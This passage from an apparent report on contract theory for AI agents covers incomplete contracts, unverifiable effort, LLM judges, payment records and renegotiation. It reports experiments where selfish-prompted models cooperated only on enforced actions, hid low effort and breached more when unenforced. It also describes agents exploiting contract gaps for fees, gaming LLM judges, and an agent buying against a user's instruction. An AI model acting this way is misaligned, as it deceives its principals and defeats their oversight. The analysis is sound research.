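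Suppose the true cost is 4 and the producer claims 8. The chain names 4, so the test price is 6. The producer would gain 2 by supplying at that price, so it does, which proves that its cost is not 8. Suppose instead that the producer truthfully announces 4 and the chain falsely names 2. The producer would lose 1 at the test price of 3, so it refuses and the chain pays the fine. Since both firms can work this out in advance, the producer tells the truth and the chain does not challenge it.

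Maskin and Tirole proved a general result of this kind. It requires that both parties learn the facts afterwards, that a court can check whether a proposed action is possible, and that the parties can commit not to renegotiate. The contract must also never need to distinguish between situations whose differences don't affect anyone's payoffs.

They give an example in which that last requirement fails. A worker makes a widget, which comes out blue if the worker tries hard and red if not. Effort also makes high quality more likely, but luck plays a part. If the parties had foreseen the colours, they could have agreed on a fixed payment for any blue widget, so that the worker would not suffer from bad luck. If they did not foresee them, no procedure can bring the colour into the contract later, because neither party's payoffs depend on it. The worker's pay then has to depend on quality, so the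 worker bears the risk of bad luck.

Segal, and Hart and Moore in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), replied with models in which contracts remain incomplete. According to Hart's later summary, these models assume that neither party minds risk, that no third party can take part, and that the parties can always renegotiate after completing any procedure. Without a third party, each fine goes to the other firm, which then has a reason to provoke it. Maskin and Tirole's answer for parties who dislike risk was a fine of random size, which can hurt the payer a great deal while being worth nothing on balance to the recipient.

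Hart considers the assumptions behind the replies strong and is uncomfortable relying on them. But 18 years after Maskin and Tirole published their procedure, he knew of no real contract that used one like it, and he concluded that people are not fully rational. In *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin (2002) accepted the theory's insights about ownership but objected to its foundations.

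Software could make these procedures more practical. An agent can easily follow a long list of steps, and a program that holds the fines could make a procedure impossible to cancel once it has begun. Maskin and Tirole suggested registering the contract publicly and carrying out the procedure before an arbitrator. But each agent would need to be confident that the other understood the facts and the rules, since a single mistaken challenge triggers large fines. The experiments in the previous section did not test such procedures.

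### A theorem about coarse contracts

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to AI agents in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. They argue that if contracts cannot distinguish all the situations that matter, selfish agents will lose some of the possible gain under any realistic contract.

For example, suppose the producer's agent sends the chain one forecast a week, for either fresh or frozen food. In half of all weeks, demand is volatile for fresh food and stable for frozen food, and in the other half the reverse is true. A forecast for the volatile category costs the producer 2 and is worth 5 to the chain, a joint gain of 3. A forecast for the stable category costs 1 and is worth 3, a joint gain of 2. Both agents can see which category is volatile, but the firms have no definition of "volatile" that they could put in a contract.

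The contract can set one price for fresh forecasts and another for frozen ones. It must pay at least 1 more for fresh to get a fresh forecast when fresh food is volatile, and at least 1 more for frozen to get a frozen forecast in the other weeks. No pair of prices can do both, so the best pair always favours one category. The joint gain is then 3 in half the weeks and 2 in the rest, which averages 2.5 a week, 0.5 less than if the firms gained 3 every week.

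Huang and colleagues represent the possible situations as a finite set of states, each with a known probability. The contract's language groups these states into cells, and the contract must apply the same rule to every state in a cell. In the example, the two kinds of week are two states in one cell. The researchers call a cell incontractible if no single combination of actions gives the highest total payoff in all its states.

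They then define the cooperation gap of a contract *M*:

gap(*M*) = the average over all states *s* of [*W*(*s*) − *V*(*M*, *s*)]

Here *W*(*s*) is the highest total payoff possible in state *s*, and *V*(*M*, *s*) is the highest total payoff in any equilibrium between selfish agents under the contract. This definition favors contracts because it assumes that the agents always settle on the best equilibrium. With the best pair of prices in the example, the gap is 0.5.

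The theorem states that every contract has a positive gap if a condition called strict incontractibility holds. Under this condition, whichever contract the parties choose, there is some chance of a state in which no combination of actions with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium. The proof is short:

1. In such a state, every equilibrium has a total payoff below the maximum, so *W* − *V* is positive.
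2. In every other state, *W* − *V* is at least zero, because no equilibrium can exceed the maximum.
3. The average of these differences is therefore positive.

The proof is valid, but the condition already contains almost all of the conclusion, and the theorem adds only an averaging step. Conversely, if a contract has a positive gap, there must be a state in which no best combination of actions is an equilibrium, so the condition and the conclusion are equivalent.

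The proof also makes no real use of the cells. Suppose a forecast in the example costs the producer 1 whichever category it covers. The cell is still incontractible, because a fresh forecast is best in one state and a frozen one in the other. But if the contract pays the same price for both, the producer's agent gains nothing by sending the wrong one. Sending the useful forecast is then an equilibrium in each state, and the gap is zero. The gap is also zero in a social dilemma version of the example, where both firms send forecasts and the contract fines careless ones. In their introduction, Huang and colleagues attribute the loss to incontractible cells in social dilemmas, which is more than they prove.

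Even with the original costs, the firms can avoid the loss by letting the chain order whichever forecast it wants for a fixed price of 2. The chain will order the volatile category, which is worth 5 to it instead of 3. The contract's terms still cannot depend on the type of week, but the chain can tell the weeks apart, and the contract gives it the kind of control that Hart describes. Whether a gap exists depends on which contracts the parties may use, and strict incontractibility assumes that none of them closes it.

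In an appendix, Huang and colleagues derive that assumption from two other problems: an agent may be able to defect without leaving any evidence, or the largest possible penalty may be smaller than the gain from defecting. Both problems are serious, and later sections cover them, but neither follows from coarse contract language. Huang and colleagues accept that their result does not apply if contracts are complete, or if unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome, but they consider such conditions unrealistic.

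They also derive a minimum loss that applies to every contract. It equals the probability of the least likely state multiplied by the smallest loss that any wrong combination of actions causes. In the original example this is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as the loss under the best prices. The argument in the appendix establishes this minimum only under strict incontractibility, for a finite number of states and actions, and for equilibria in which agents do not randomise.

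If the parties are allowed to randomise, there may be no minimum loss. Suppose a careful forecast costs the producer 1 and is worth 2 to the chain, and the chain can pay 1 to check the forecast. If a check reveals carelessness, the producer pays the chain a fine *F*, which is greater than 1. The best outcome is a careful forecast and no check, but this is not an equilibrium, because the producer would be careless if it knew the chain would not check. In the only equilibrium, the producer is careless with probability 1/*F* and the chain checks with probability 1/*F*. The average loss relative to the best outcome is 2/*F*, which is 0.2 with a fine of 10 and 0.02 with a fine of 100. Some loss always remains, but a larger fine can make it as small as the parties like.

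The minimum may also be too small to matter. With a thousand equally likely states instead of two, the same formula would give 0.001. The theorem is therefore best read as a precise definition of the loss from imperfect contracts. The size of that loss, and whether coarse language causes it, depend on the case.

### Whether AI can close the gaps by making drafting cheap

Language models can write clauses very cheaply, which weakens one reason for leaving gaps in contracts. The prospect that AI agents will push the cost of making deals towards zero is sometimes called the "Coasean singularity", after Ronald Coase, the economist who argued that firms exist because using markets is costly.

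Rinehart (2025) makes a version of this argument in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, using a model by Roberto Corrao, Joel Flynn and Karthik Sastry. The model separates the front-end costs of foreseeing events and writing terms from the back-end costs of gathering evidence and proving a breach. Rinehart says that even tiny front-end costs make it best to leave a contract incomplete, while back-end costs of any size do not.

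Front-end costs rise quickly with precision. A contract with 10 levels of performance must distinguish 45 pairs of levels, and one with 20 levels must distinguish 190. Each new level also brings less benefit, because it refines a narrower range of cases. Back-end costs arise only for actions that occur, so they stay more in line with the benefits. If AI reduces front-end costs, contracts should become more precise.

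The same model suggests that contracts will not become complete, because any front-end cost above zero leaves gaps. These gaps could also shrink slowly as drafting gets cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that drafting costs grow with the square of the number of levels, while the loss from imprecision shrinks with the square of that number. Making drafting 10,000 times cheaper would justify only ten times as many levels.

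Lower drafting costs also leave the other causes of incompleteness in place. A model can list far more possible events than a lawyer would, but it cannot list them all. Rinehart notes that specifying every contingency may exceed the available computing power, and that data logs or an AI system's explanations may not meet legal standards of proof. Being able to write more clauses will not close gaps that parties leave on purpose, either to wait for better information or to hide what they know.

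An agent may also not know what its principal wants. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect agents to make it much easier to research markets and compare prices. But they consider it generally infeasible to specify a person's preferences over a large range of options, just as it is to write a complete contract. An agent that only partly knows its principal's preferences could write a very detailed contract for something the principal doesn't want.

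Rinehart also suspects that courts would reject a contract negotiated by two AI agents, because US states let only lawyers draft legal documents for other people. That outcome seems doubtful, since people may write their own contracts and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets electronic agents form them. The limits on foresight, evidence and knowledge of preferences are stronger reasons to expect gaps in contracts to remain.

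### Perfect enforcement of the wrong terms

Gaps in a contract are especially risky when enforcement is strict. Ciliberto and colleagues designed the Airlock, which blocks any action an agent cannot prove compliant. They give the example of a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates and destinations. An agent could book a flight to Rome for 3 May and a hotel in Madrid for 10 June, and the Airlock would accept both bookings because they satisfy the contract. If the contract also releases a fee once both bookings exist, the agent can collect it even though the bookings don't make a usable trip.

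The agent might intend no harm and only be looking for the cheapest bookings that satisfy the written terms. Unlike the Airlock, a court could fill the gap in the contract with terms implied by law or custom. It would probably conclude that the traveller wanted the flight and the hotel for the same trip.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI agents to look for such gaps before the parties sign. A drafting agent would turn the parties' intentions into formal clauses, explain the clauses in ordinary language and search for outcomes that comply with them but make no sense. It could show the traveller the mismatched bookings and ask whether they would be acceptable. The parties could also reuse templates that others have reviewed. Either side might still propose clauses that look reasonable individually but together favour that side, so the parties need to review the agreement as a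 whole. Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested how many gaps a drafting agent would find, and even a good search helps only if somebody recognises that an outcome is bad.

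## Actions that no outsider can verify

A contract can define a breach exactly and still fail if nobody can prove to the enforcer that the breach happened. Contract theorists therefore call an action observable if the other party can see it, and verifiable if that party can also prove it to the enforcer.

Suppose the grocery chain hires another company's agent to research whether it should open shops in a new region. The contract requires a thorough report of at least 30 pages by Friday. The report arrives on Thursday, with 35 pages and 60 sources. The chain's managers know the region and can tell within an hour that the analysis is poor. An arbitrator can verify the delivery date, the page count and the list of sources. But the parties never agreed on a test for "thorough", and the research company can answer that the question was hard. The quality of the report is therefore observable but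 not verifiable.

When an AI agent writes a report for its managers, both they and outsiders may be unable to verify how much effort it made. The agent might have read every source or only skimmed the summaries, and the managers cannot tell whether a weak report comes from carelessness or bad luck. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard.

What a party can prove also depends on the enforcer. An arbitrator from the grocery trade might recognise a poor report, and a general court could hear expert witnesses. A smart contract could check little more than the report's date and length. Automatic enforcement is faster and cheaper than a court, but it often covers fewer kinds of conduct.

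An outsider cannot tell from a log of the pages an AI agent opened and the tools it used whether the agent weighed what it read sensibly. Such logs might still make an AI agent's effort easier to prove than a person's. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for unreliable agents, will work well for AI. Kolt argues that people cannot interpret these agents' decisions and that the agents act at unprecedented speed and scale.

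### How reliable the proof must be

In the forecast example, the sender gains 1 from a careless forecast, and the contract sets a fine of 1.5 for carelessness. If the injured firm can prove carelessness with probability *p*, the sender expects to lose 1.5*p* on average, so the fine deters carelessness only if *p* is above two thirds. When the evidence is weaker, a larger fine can still deter carelessness if it exceeds 1/*p*.

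This calculation assumes that the enforcer never fines a careful firm. Let *q* be the probability that it does. If the other firm cooperates, a careful firm expects 2 − *qf* and a careless one 3 − *pf*, where *f* is the fine. Being careful is the better choice only if *f*(*p* − *q*) > 1. So deterrence depends on how much more often the enforcer fines careless firms than careful ones.

The same formula applies if the firms stop trying to prove care and instead fine every large error, which they could find by comparing each forecast with later sales. Suppose a careful forecast is badly wrong in 20 per cent of weeks and a careless one in 60 per cent. The difference is 0.4, so the fine must exceed 2.5. A careful firm then pays more than 0.5 a week on average despite its care. If both firms are careful, the fines they pay each other balance out on average, but either could have an expensive run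 of bad weeks.

No fine can deter defection if cooperating and defecting leave the same evidence. A contract based on that evidence must attach the same payment to both actions, so the payment cancels out when the agent compares them. An agent that would have defected without the contract still does. Huang and colleagues, whose theorem concerns contracts that cannot distinguish situations, prove a version of this result in an appendix.

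### Rewarding only what can be measured

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that when only part of a job can be verified, rewarding that part can lead to worse work overall.

Suppose the research agent has ten units of computing time. Finding a source takes one unit and checking it takes another, and the chain values only sources that the agent has checked. For a flat fee, an agent that follows its instructions finds and checks five sources. The chain can count citations, so it adds a bonus for each one. With the bonus, the agent earns the most by citing ten sources and checking none, and the chain pays more for a report it cannot use.

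An agent that divides limited effort between two tasks puts each extra unit of effort where it earns more, so it will do both only if an extra unit earns the same in each. If nobody can measure the checking, extra checking earns nothing, and the chain can get the agent to do both only by offering no extra reward for citations. Holmström and Milgrom used this reasoning to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even where they could measure some of the work.

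The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. If checking one source usually led the agent to others, a bonus for citations would encourage checking too. The flat fee also works only if the agent is willing to do some work without a bonus. An agent that only minimised its computing costs would take the fee and do no more than the chain could verify.

### An experiment with hidden effort

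Huang and colleagues tested how language models behave when a contract covers what they do but not how hard they try. They used prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts from *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of 1,535 high-stakes scenarios in which leading models reached the best joint outcome 61 per cent of the time. In a stag hunt, an agent does best by matching the other agent's choice to cooperate or defect.

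In one scenario, two companies rent out AI models that criminals could use for fraud. Each company either enforces safeguards, which counts as cooperating, or relaxes them. Each choice has a high-effort and a low-effort version, so each company has four possible actions. High-effort enforcement means careful monitoring and human review, while low-effort enforcement means mostly ticking boxes. A contract could depend on whether a company enforced safeguards, but not on how much effort it put in.

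The payoffs for the four actions come from a formula applied to the original game's payoffs. The table below shows the results for the forecast example when both agents cooperate, with the first agent's payoff first. All payoffs are multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions. In the original game, mutual cooperation gives each agent 24 and mutual defection gives each 12.

| First agent's effort | Second agent: high effort | Second agent: low effort |
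|---|---|---|
| High | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
| Low | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

Without a contract, defecting with high effort is the best choice whatever the other agent does, and each agent ends up with 10. If a contract forces both to cooperate, they play the game in the table. Two selfish agents will not both choose high effort, because either could then gain 2 by slacking. But if one slacks, the other gets 19 by working, instead of 18 by slacking too. In the best equilibrium, one works and the other slacks, for a total of 43, compared with 44 if both worked.

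Huang and colleagues compared three contract conditions:

- No contract. The agents chose their actions without communicating.
- Unenforced written contract. The agents negotiated for up to five turns, knowing that nobody would enforce the result.
- Contract in code. The agents negotiated in the same way, knowing that a program would enforce the result. Another language model wrote the program, which could fine an agent, transfer payoffs or replace a decision to defect. It could neither detect nor change effort.

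They combined each condition with three prompts. The selfish prompt told the model to maximise its own payoff, the prosocial prompt told it to maximise the group's total, and the third gave neither instruction. The models were GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. Each model played against a copy of itself in 30 scenarios per type of game, with five repetitions.

The researchers measured efficiency, the share of games that ended with the highest total payoff, which in these games required both agents to cooperate with high effort. The five models' average efficiency in the prisoner's dilemma was as follows.

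| Contract | Selfish prompt | No such prompt | Prosocial prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced by code | 38.9% | 87.3% | 99.9% |
| Written, unenforced | 10.4% | 88.7% | 100% |
| None | 0% | 9.2% | 99.5% |

Enforcement improved selfish models' conduct mainly where the contract covered it. Under contracts in code, they cooperated in 82 per cent of cases, but efficiency stayed at about 40 per cent. In the stag hunt, they cooperated in 98 per cent of cases, with efficiency at 32 per cent. The researchers also ran the games with only the original two actions, so that models could not hide how much effort they made. The efficiency gap between selfish and prosocial models under contracts in code was then 16 percentage points, compared with 60 in the four-action prisoner's dilemma. Most of the shortfall therefore seems to come from hidden effort.

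The efficiency measure makes that shortfall look larger than it is. In the example above, it counts a total of 43 as a failure, just like the 20 from mutual defection. In the stag hunt, selfish models with contracts in code had an efficiency of only 32 per cent, yet they earned 87 per cent of what prosocial models earned without a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, they earned 63 per cent, because the remaining defections reduced earnings more.

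The averages also hide differences between models. With the selfish prompt and an unenforced contract, four of the five models never reached the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 mini reached it in 52 per cent of games, which accounts for the whole 10.4 per cent average. With an enforceable contract, its rate was 38 per cent, although the margins of error overlap. GPT-4o reached the best outcome in under 1 per cent of games even with enforcement, and Huang and colleagues note that it wrote less effective contracts.

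Enforcement added nothing for models without a selfish or prosocial prompt. Their efficiency rose from 9.2 per cent to nearly 90 per cent once they had an agreement, whether or not a program enforced it. In the stag hunt they did somewhat better without enforcement (94.4 per cent) than with it (82.4 per cent). They also usually chose high effort, although no contract could require it, which suggests that an agreement can lead a model to do more than it requires.

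However, the experiment does not isolate the cause of the improvement. A sample prompt in the appendix includes a statement that both parties have agreed to the terms and the instruction "Honor your commitment", so the models may simply have obeyed. Some of the improvement could also come from the conversation, since agents without a contract had no chance to talk.

The prosocial results need even more caution because the prompt nearly determines the answer. Each scenario lists the payoffs for every combination of actions, so a model seeking the highest total only has to find the largest sum. Both players also received the same prompt. The efficiency of 99.5 per cent without any contract therefore shows that the models can follow this instruction, but not that a model trained to care about others would keep working hard when its partner slacked or its principal told it to cut costs.

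In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast a fixed contract in the two-action games and varied only what they told it about enforcement. It broke the contract in 4 per cent of decisions when it expected enforcement and in 27.3 per cent when it did not. So expecting enforcement can deter a model, but every breach in this test was visible.

The experiment does not directly test Holmström and Milgrom's result, because cooperating did not use up resources that an agent could have spent on effort. Rewarding cooperation therefore could not draw those resources away from effort.

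### The gap between a record and the world

A program that enforces a contract relies on records, which can be authentic but false. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, a program called the Airlock carries out an agent's action only with a proof that the action complies. Proof-Carrying Contracts treats the truth of the records as a separate problem from checking proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues set two conditions for a guarantee about records to become a guarantee about the world. The first, fidelity, is that the records must continue to describe the world correctly while the contract runs. The second, adequacy, is that whenever the records are correct and satisfy the contract, the world must be as the parties intended.

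In the travel example, the Airlock pays the agency once it has recorded the hotel bookings and the visa. The Airlock can check that the booking service issued a confirmation by authenticating the message, but this doesn't show that the hotel is holding the room and will keep holding it until the confirmation expires. If the hotel has overbooked, every proof can be correct and the agency can collect its fee even though the family has no room.

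The guarantee about the family's rooms therefore depends on outside services behaving as specified. The Airlock must also allow for delays, because a confirmation that was valid when the agent wrote its proof may expire before the Airlock pays the fee.

The Airlock has more control over the family's budget of 2,000 euros, because it holds the payment credentials. Before it asks the payment provider to authorise a charge, it records the maximum possible charge. If the agent books a room for up to 900 euros, the Airlock immediately deducts all 900 from the budget, even if the hotel charges only 870 a week later. If the Airlock waited for receipts, the agent could commit 900 euros three times before the first charge appeared.

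Spending stays within the budget if each payment meets two conditions. The charge must be no more than the limit the provider authorised, and that limit must be no more than the amount in the Airlock's record. Total charges then cannot exceed the recorded total, which the contract keeps at or below 2,000 euros. The Airlock can ensure the second condition itself, but the first depends on the provider refusing any charge above the limit. If the provider tolerates small excesses, the Airlock has to include them in its record.

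Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that before signing, the parties list such assumptions and record the evidence for each, who is responsible for it and what happens if it proves false. A contract could include an automatic remedy, such as a refund from reserved funds when the provider's statements don't match the payment instructions. But the remedy can respond only to a failure that appears in the records. They may show that a booking was cancelled, but they probably won't show that a room was beside a noisy building site.

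### Language models as judges

Parties can make a question of quality verifiable by agreeing in advance to accept a chosen judge's rating, as the family and the travel agency do when they let a language model rate the hotels. The agent can then prove what rating a hotel received, but the rating doesn't prove that the family would like the hotel.

This gives the people who supply the evidence a reason to shape it. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a hotel description could earn a favourable verdict even if the hotel is not desirable. This is another form of the multitask problem, since effort on the description may bring a greater reward than effort on finding a good room.

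The formula for fines can show whether such a verifier is good enough. Suppose a model reviews the two firms' forecasts, detecting 80 per cent of careless ones and wrongly condemning 10 per cent of careful ones. The difference is 0.7, so a fine of 1.5 costs a careless firm 1.05 more on average than a careful one, which is just enough to deter carelessness. If firms learn to make careless forecasts look careful and the detection rate falls to 60 per cent, the difference shrinks to 0.5 and the fine has to exceed 2.

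Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties test the judge on borderline and deliberately misleading cases, specify what evidence it receives, and limit repeated requests for a better verdict. The Airlock keeps the first verdict on record even when it is mistaken, so the contract should state what new evidence would justify another assessment. Ciliberto and colleagues leave it to future work to evaluate how well these measures work.

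A party could get around limits on repeated requests if the model is publicly available. Both parties know the model and the prompt from the start, so one of them could run its own copy, revise the evidence until the rating is high enough, and then make a single official request. Keeping part of the prompt secret would make this harder, but the other party would then have to trust whoever wrote it.

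Judges do better when they need no outside evidence. The judge in CT-Bench, the board-game benchmark, made very few errors, but it only had to decide whether a written agreement covered a particular move, and the game supplied all the facts. Its accuracy is weak evidence of how well a model would judge hotels or market research.

### What payment logs can settle

When an agent's purchase leads to a dispute, the first question is often whether the principal authorised it. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under 30 dollars but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer can show that the order came through the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing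 in them links the charge to the task.

The problem comes partly from how users give agents access to their accounts. An agent often presents an access token, a piece of data that lets it use a service without the user's password. The user may have approved the token weeks earlier for purchases in general. The retailer can see that the token is valid, but it can't see the user's instruction not to buy, which stays with the agent's provider.

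Fortune lists what a complete chain of evidence would need:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the agent at that time and the task;
- limits specific to the task;
- a link between the different companies' records of the transaction;
- a check before each action;
- records that reveal any later alteration.

The provider would turn the shirt request into limits that other systems can enforce, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase, and the user would approve them before the agent started. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the government's standards institute to identify or develop standards for verifying a user's authorisation. The bill would not expressly require evidence that connects the different companies' systems.

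A complete chain would settle the dispute about the shirt, because the user had clearly ruled out a purchase. It would help much less if the agent stayed within its authority but chose badly. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday for up to 5,000 dollars. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and it accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

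Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates to record what a user asked for and approved. Wagman notes that a signature cannot prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, avoids some disputes about whether the agent did what the user wanted by having the user approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear because it removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

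More detailed mandates would make some bad choices verifiable. If the family had stated its dates and required the agent to ask before buying anything nonrefundable, an outsider could use the log to prove that the flights broke the mandate. Wagman also recommends deciding in advance who bears the loss, for example by asking which party could have prevented it most cheaply. The card industry did something similar when it made companies that had not adopted chip technology pay for certain counterfeit fraud. It is much easier to prove whether a shop has a chip reader than whether it was careful.

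Rules of this kind replace a question that nobody can settle with one that people can answer by checking a record. They work only for choices that somebody thought to specify. If the family had not set a maximum distance from the beach, the log would show a hotel within budget and a completed booking, and the family could not prove a breach.

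## Agreements that the parties later rewrite

Renegotiation means changing an agreement by mutual consent after making it. The parties will want to renegotiate whenever they both prefer another outcome to the one their contract prescribes. This can fix a contract that no longer makes sense, but it can also cancel the penalty that was supposed to deter a breach.

Suppose the grocery chain and the food producer have agreed to exchange careful forecasts, and a safety recall then takes one of the producer's products off the shelves. A careful forecast for that product still costs the producer 1 but is now worth nothing to the chain. If the producer pays the chain 0.5 to drop the obligation, each firm is 0.5 better off than if the producer had made the forecast.

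*Strategic renegotiation* (Huberman and Kahn, 1988) gives an example in which the parties sign a contract that they already expect to change, and the change is socially desirable. In the example, complex contracts are more expensive to write and enforce, so the parties have a reason to begin with a simple one and adjust it later.

### A penalty that both parties would rather cancel

The same freedom causes trouble when a penalty destroys something of value. Suppose each firm deposits 1.5 with a program before the agents exchange forecasts. The program returns the deposit if the firm's agent cooperates and destroys it if the agent defects. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 from cooperating.

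Suppose the firms can change the agreement after the forecasts arrive but before the program destroys anything. The producer's agent has defected, so the chain has earned nothing. Destroying the producer's deposit would not help the chain, and both firms would rather share the deposit than destroy it. If they split it equally, the producer loses only 0.75 and ends with 2.25, more than it would have earned by cooperating.

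| Grocery chain's agent | Producer's agent | Payoffs if the program destroys deposits | Payoffs if the firms renegotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | 0, 1.5 | 0.75, 2.25 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1.5, 0 | 2.25, 0.75 |
| Defects | Defects | −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 |

In the right-hand column, defecting is again the better choice whatever the other agent does. The firms are back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the enforcer was able and willing to act.

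A larger deposit can restore deterrence. Under an equal split, the defector loses half the deposit, so the deposit has to exceed 2 instead of 1. But the split depends on bargaining. The chain gets nothing if the talks fail, so a defector who bargains hard might persuade it to accept a tenth of the deposit, which would then have to exceed 10.

Paying the fine to the victim avoids the problem. If the producer owes the chain 1.5, any reduction costs the chain exactly what it saves the producer. The firms therefore have no joint gain to share, and the chain will refuse to waive the fine. The contract that Christoffersen and colleagues designed for this game works this way.

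However, the chain now profits from a finding of breach even when no breach occurred. Suppose an arbitrator wrongly rules against 10 per cent of careful forecasts. A false complaint then brings the chain 0.15 on average, and an AI agent might be able to file one for almost nothing. Charging 0.2 for each failed complaint would turn this gain into an average loss of 0.03. A true complaint with an 80 per cent chance of success would still bring 1.16 on average.

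Paying the fine to a third party would remove the temptation to make false complaints, but the two firms would again jointly lose the 1.5, and both would gain by agreeing to keep it. Maskin and Tirole's procedure for revealing a producer's true cost relies on fines of this kind, so it requires the parties to commit not to renegotiate.

### Investment, effort and forgiveness

In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Hart and Moore asked how far parties can fill gaps in a contract by including a procedure for revising the price. They found that such procedures can take only a very limited range of forms, because the parties can always discard the original contract and negotiate a new one. In their model, a court can tell whether the parties traded, but if they did not, it cannot tell which of them refused.

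For example, suppose the chain agrees to pay 8 for a product that costs 3 to make. If the product turns out to be worth only 7 to the chain, the chain will refuse it at 8, and the producer will cut the price to 7 rather than lose the sale. If the chain had trained its staff beforehand, raising the product's value in this situation to 7.5, the producer would have cut the price only to 7.5 and kept the whole benefit of the training. The chain therefore has too little reason to invest, so the hold-up problem remains even though the firms agreed on a price in advance.

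Renegotiation can also undermine incentives to work hard. Suppose the chain hires a research company and cannot observe its effort. The chain promises a bonus of 10 if the research succeeds, which happens in 80 per cent of cases with careful work and 40 per cent with careless work. Careful work costs the company 2. Because the company dislikes risk, it would value the chance of a bonus the same as a guaranteed payment of 7 after careful work, or 3 after careless work. Careful work is therefore worth 7 − 2 = 5 to the company and careless work is worth 3, so it works carefully.

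Once the work is done but before anyone knows the result, the risk no longer serves a purpose. The chain can offer to replace the bonus, which will cost it 8 on average, with a certain payment of slightly more than 7, and the company will accept. But a company that foresees this offer will slack, because it can collect the certain payment without working carefully.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, showed that the employer in such a case cannot get high effort with certainty. In equilibrium the worker works hard only some of the time, so the employer is unsure how much safe pay to offer. The best contract offers a menu, with safe pay intended for workers who made little effort and risky pay for those who made a lot. They also found that the worker may end up with more than it needed to accept the job.

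This result matters less for a large company with thousands of contracts, which would hardly mind the risk of losing one bonus. It also depends on who proposes the change. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, notes that Ma and Matthews reached the opposite conclusion in models where the worker makes the offer. A platform for AI agents could therefore try letting only the worker propose new terms, although the employer might find a way around the rule.

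Parties may also want to reopen a contract after the uncertainty ends. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract renegotiation in models of asymmetric information*, consider parties who accept some inefficiency in exchange for protection against risk. Once they know the outcome, the protection has no further value, so they have a reason to remove the inefficiency.

Threats to stop cooperating have the same problem. Two agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly might each threaten to defect forever if the other defects once. But carrying out the threat would hurt both, so after a defection either could suggest forgetting it and cooperating again. If both expect this, the threat deters neither. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore looked for punishments that the victim would not want to skip.

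In the prisoner's dilemma, the punishment can require the offender to cooperate for a while as the victim defects. Suppose the two firms exchange forecasts every week and the punishment lasts one week. An agent that defects gains 1 that week, by getting 3 instead of 2, and loses 2 the next, by getting 0 instead of 2. The threat deters any agent that values next week's payoffs more than half as much as this week's. The offender will also accept the punishment, since refusing would earn it 1 instead of 0 but delay the return to mutual cooperation. The victim gets 3 during the punishment, so it does not want to shorten it. Van Damme (1989) made similar observations about this game in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, and Farrell and Maskin generalised them.

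Other games offer no such punishment. In one variant of rock paper scissors, the winner gets 1 and both players get nothing if they choose the same object. The players could average a half each by avoiding ties, but Farrell and Maskin showed that the only agreement to survive renegotiation gives them a third each, the same as playing without an agreement. When two firms collude on prices, each must receive almost a third of the joint profit for the agreement to survive. So the prospect of renegotiation can also weaken agreements that harm everybody else. *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"* (Günther, 2017) corrected a mistake in one step of Farrell and Maskin's main proof, and their conditions still hold.

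A contract term can matter even if the parties always soften it. In *Relational Contracting, Negotiation, and External Enforcement* (2020), Miller, Olsen and Watson model long relationships in which strict terms never take effect but influence the bargaining, because they would apply if the talks failed.

### Code that nobody can change

An obvious remedy is a contract that nobody can edit, such as a blockchain program with no cancel function. This works in the deposit example if the program itself detects a careless forecast and immediately destroys the deposit. The defector then ends with 1.5, and no later agreement can restore the deposit.

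But the program may have to wait for the injured firm to report the breach. In that case the producer can offer the chain 0.75 to stay silent. If no breach is reported, the program runs exactly as written and returns the deposit, and the firms end with the same 0.75 and 2.25 as if they had rewritten the contract.

A second contract can also offset the first. Suppose an unchangeable program will pay the research company its bonus of 10 if the work succeeds. After the company finishes the work, the chain promises it slightly more than 7 for certain, and the company promises to hand over any bonus it receives. The company's pay no longer depends on success, although the program hasn't changed. To prevent this, the program would have to control every other agreement the two parties might make, including secret ones.

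Unchangeable code also blocks useful corrections. In the recall example, if a program destroyed the deposit of any firm that didn't send a careful forecast, the producer would have to spend 1 on a worthless forecast to save its deposit of 1.5. If the program paid the 1.5 to the chain instead, the firms could repair their agreement with a second contract in which the chain promises to return it. Code is therefore hardest to escape when it destroys money, even if the contract contains a mistake.

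### Five agents fishing from one lake

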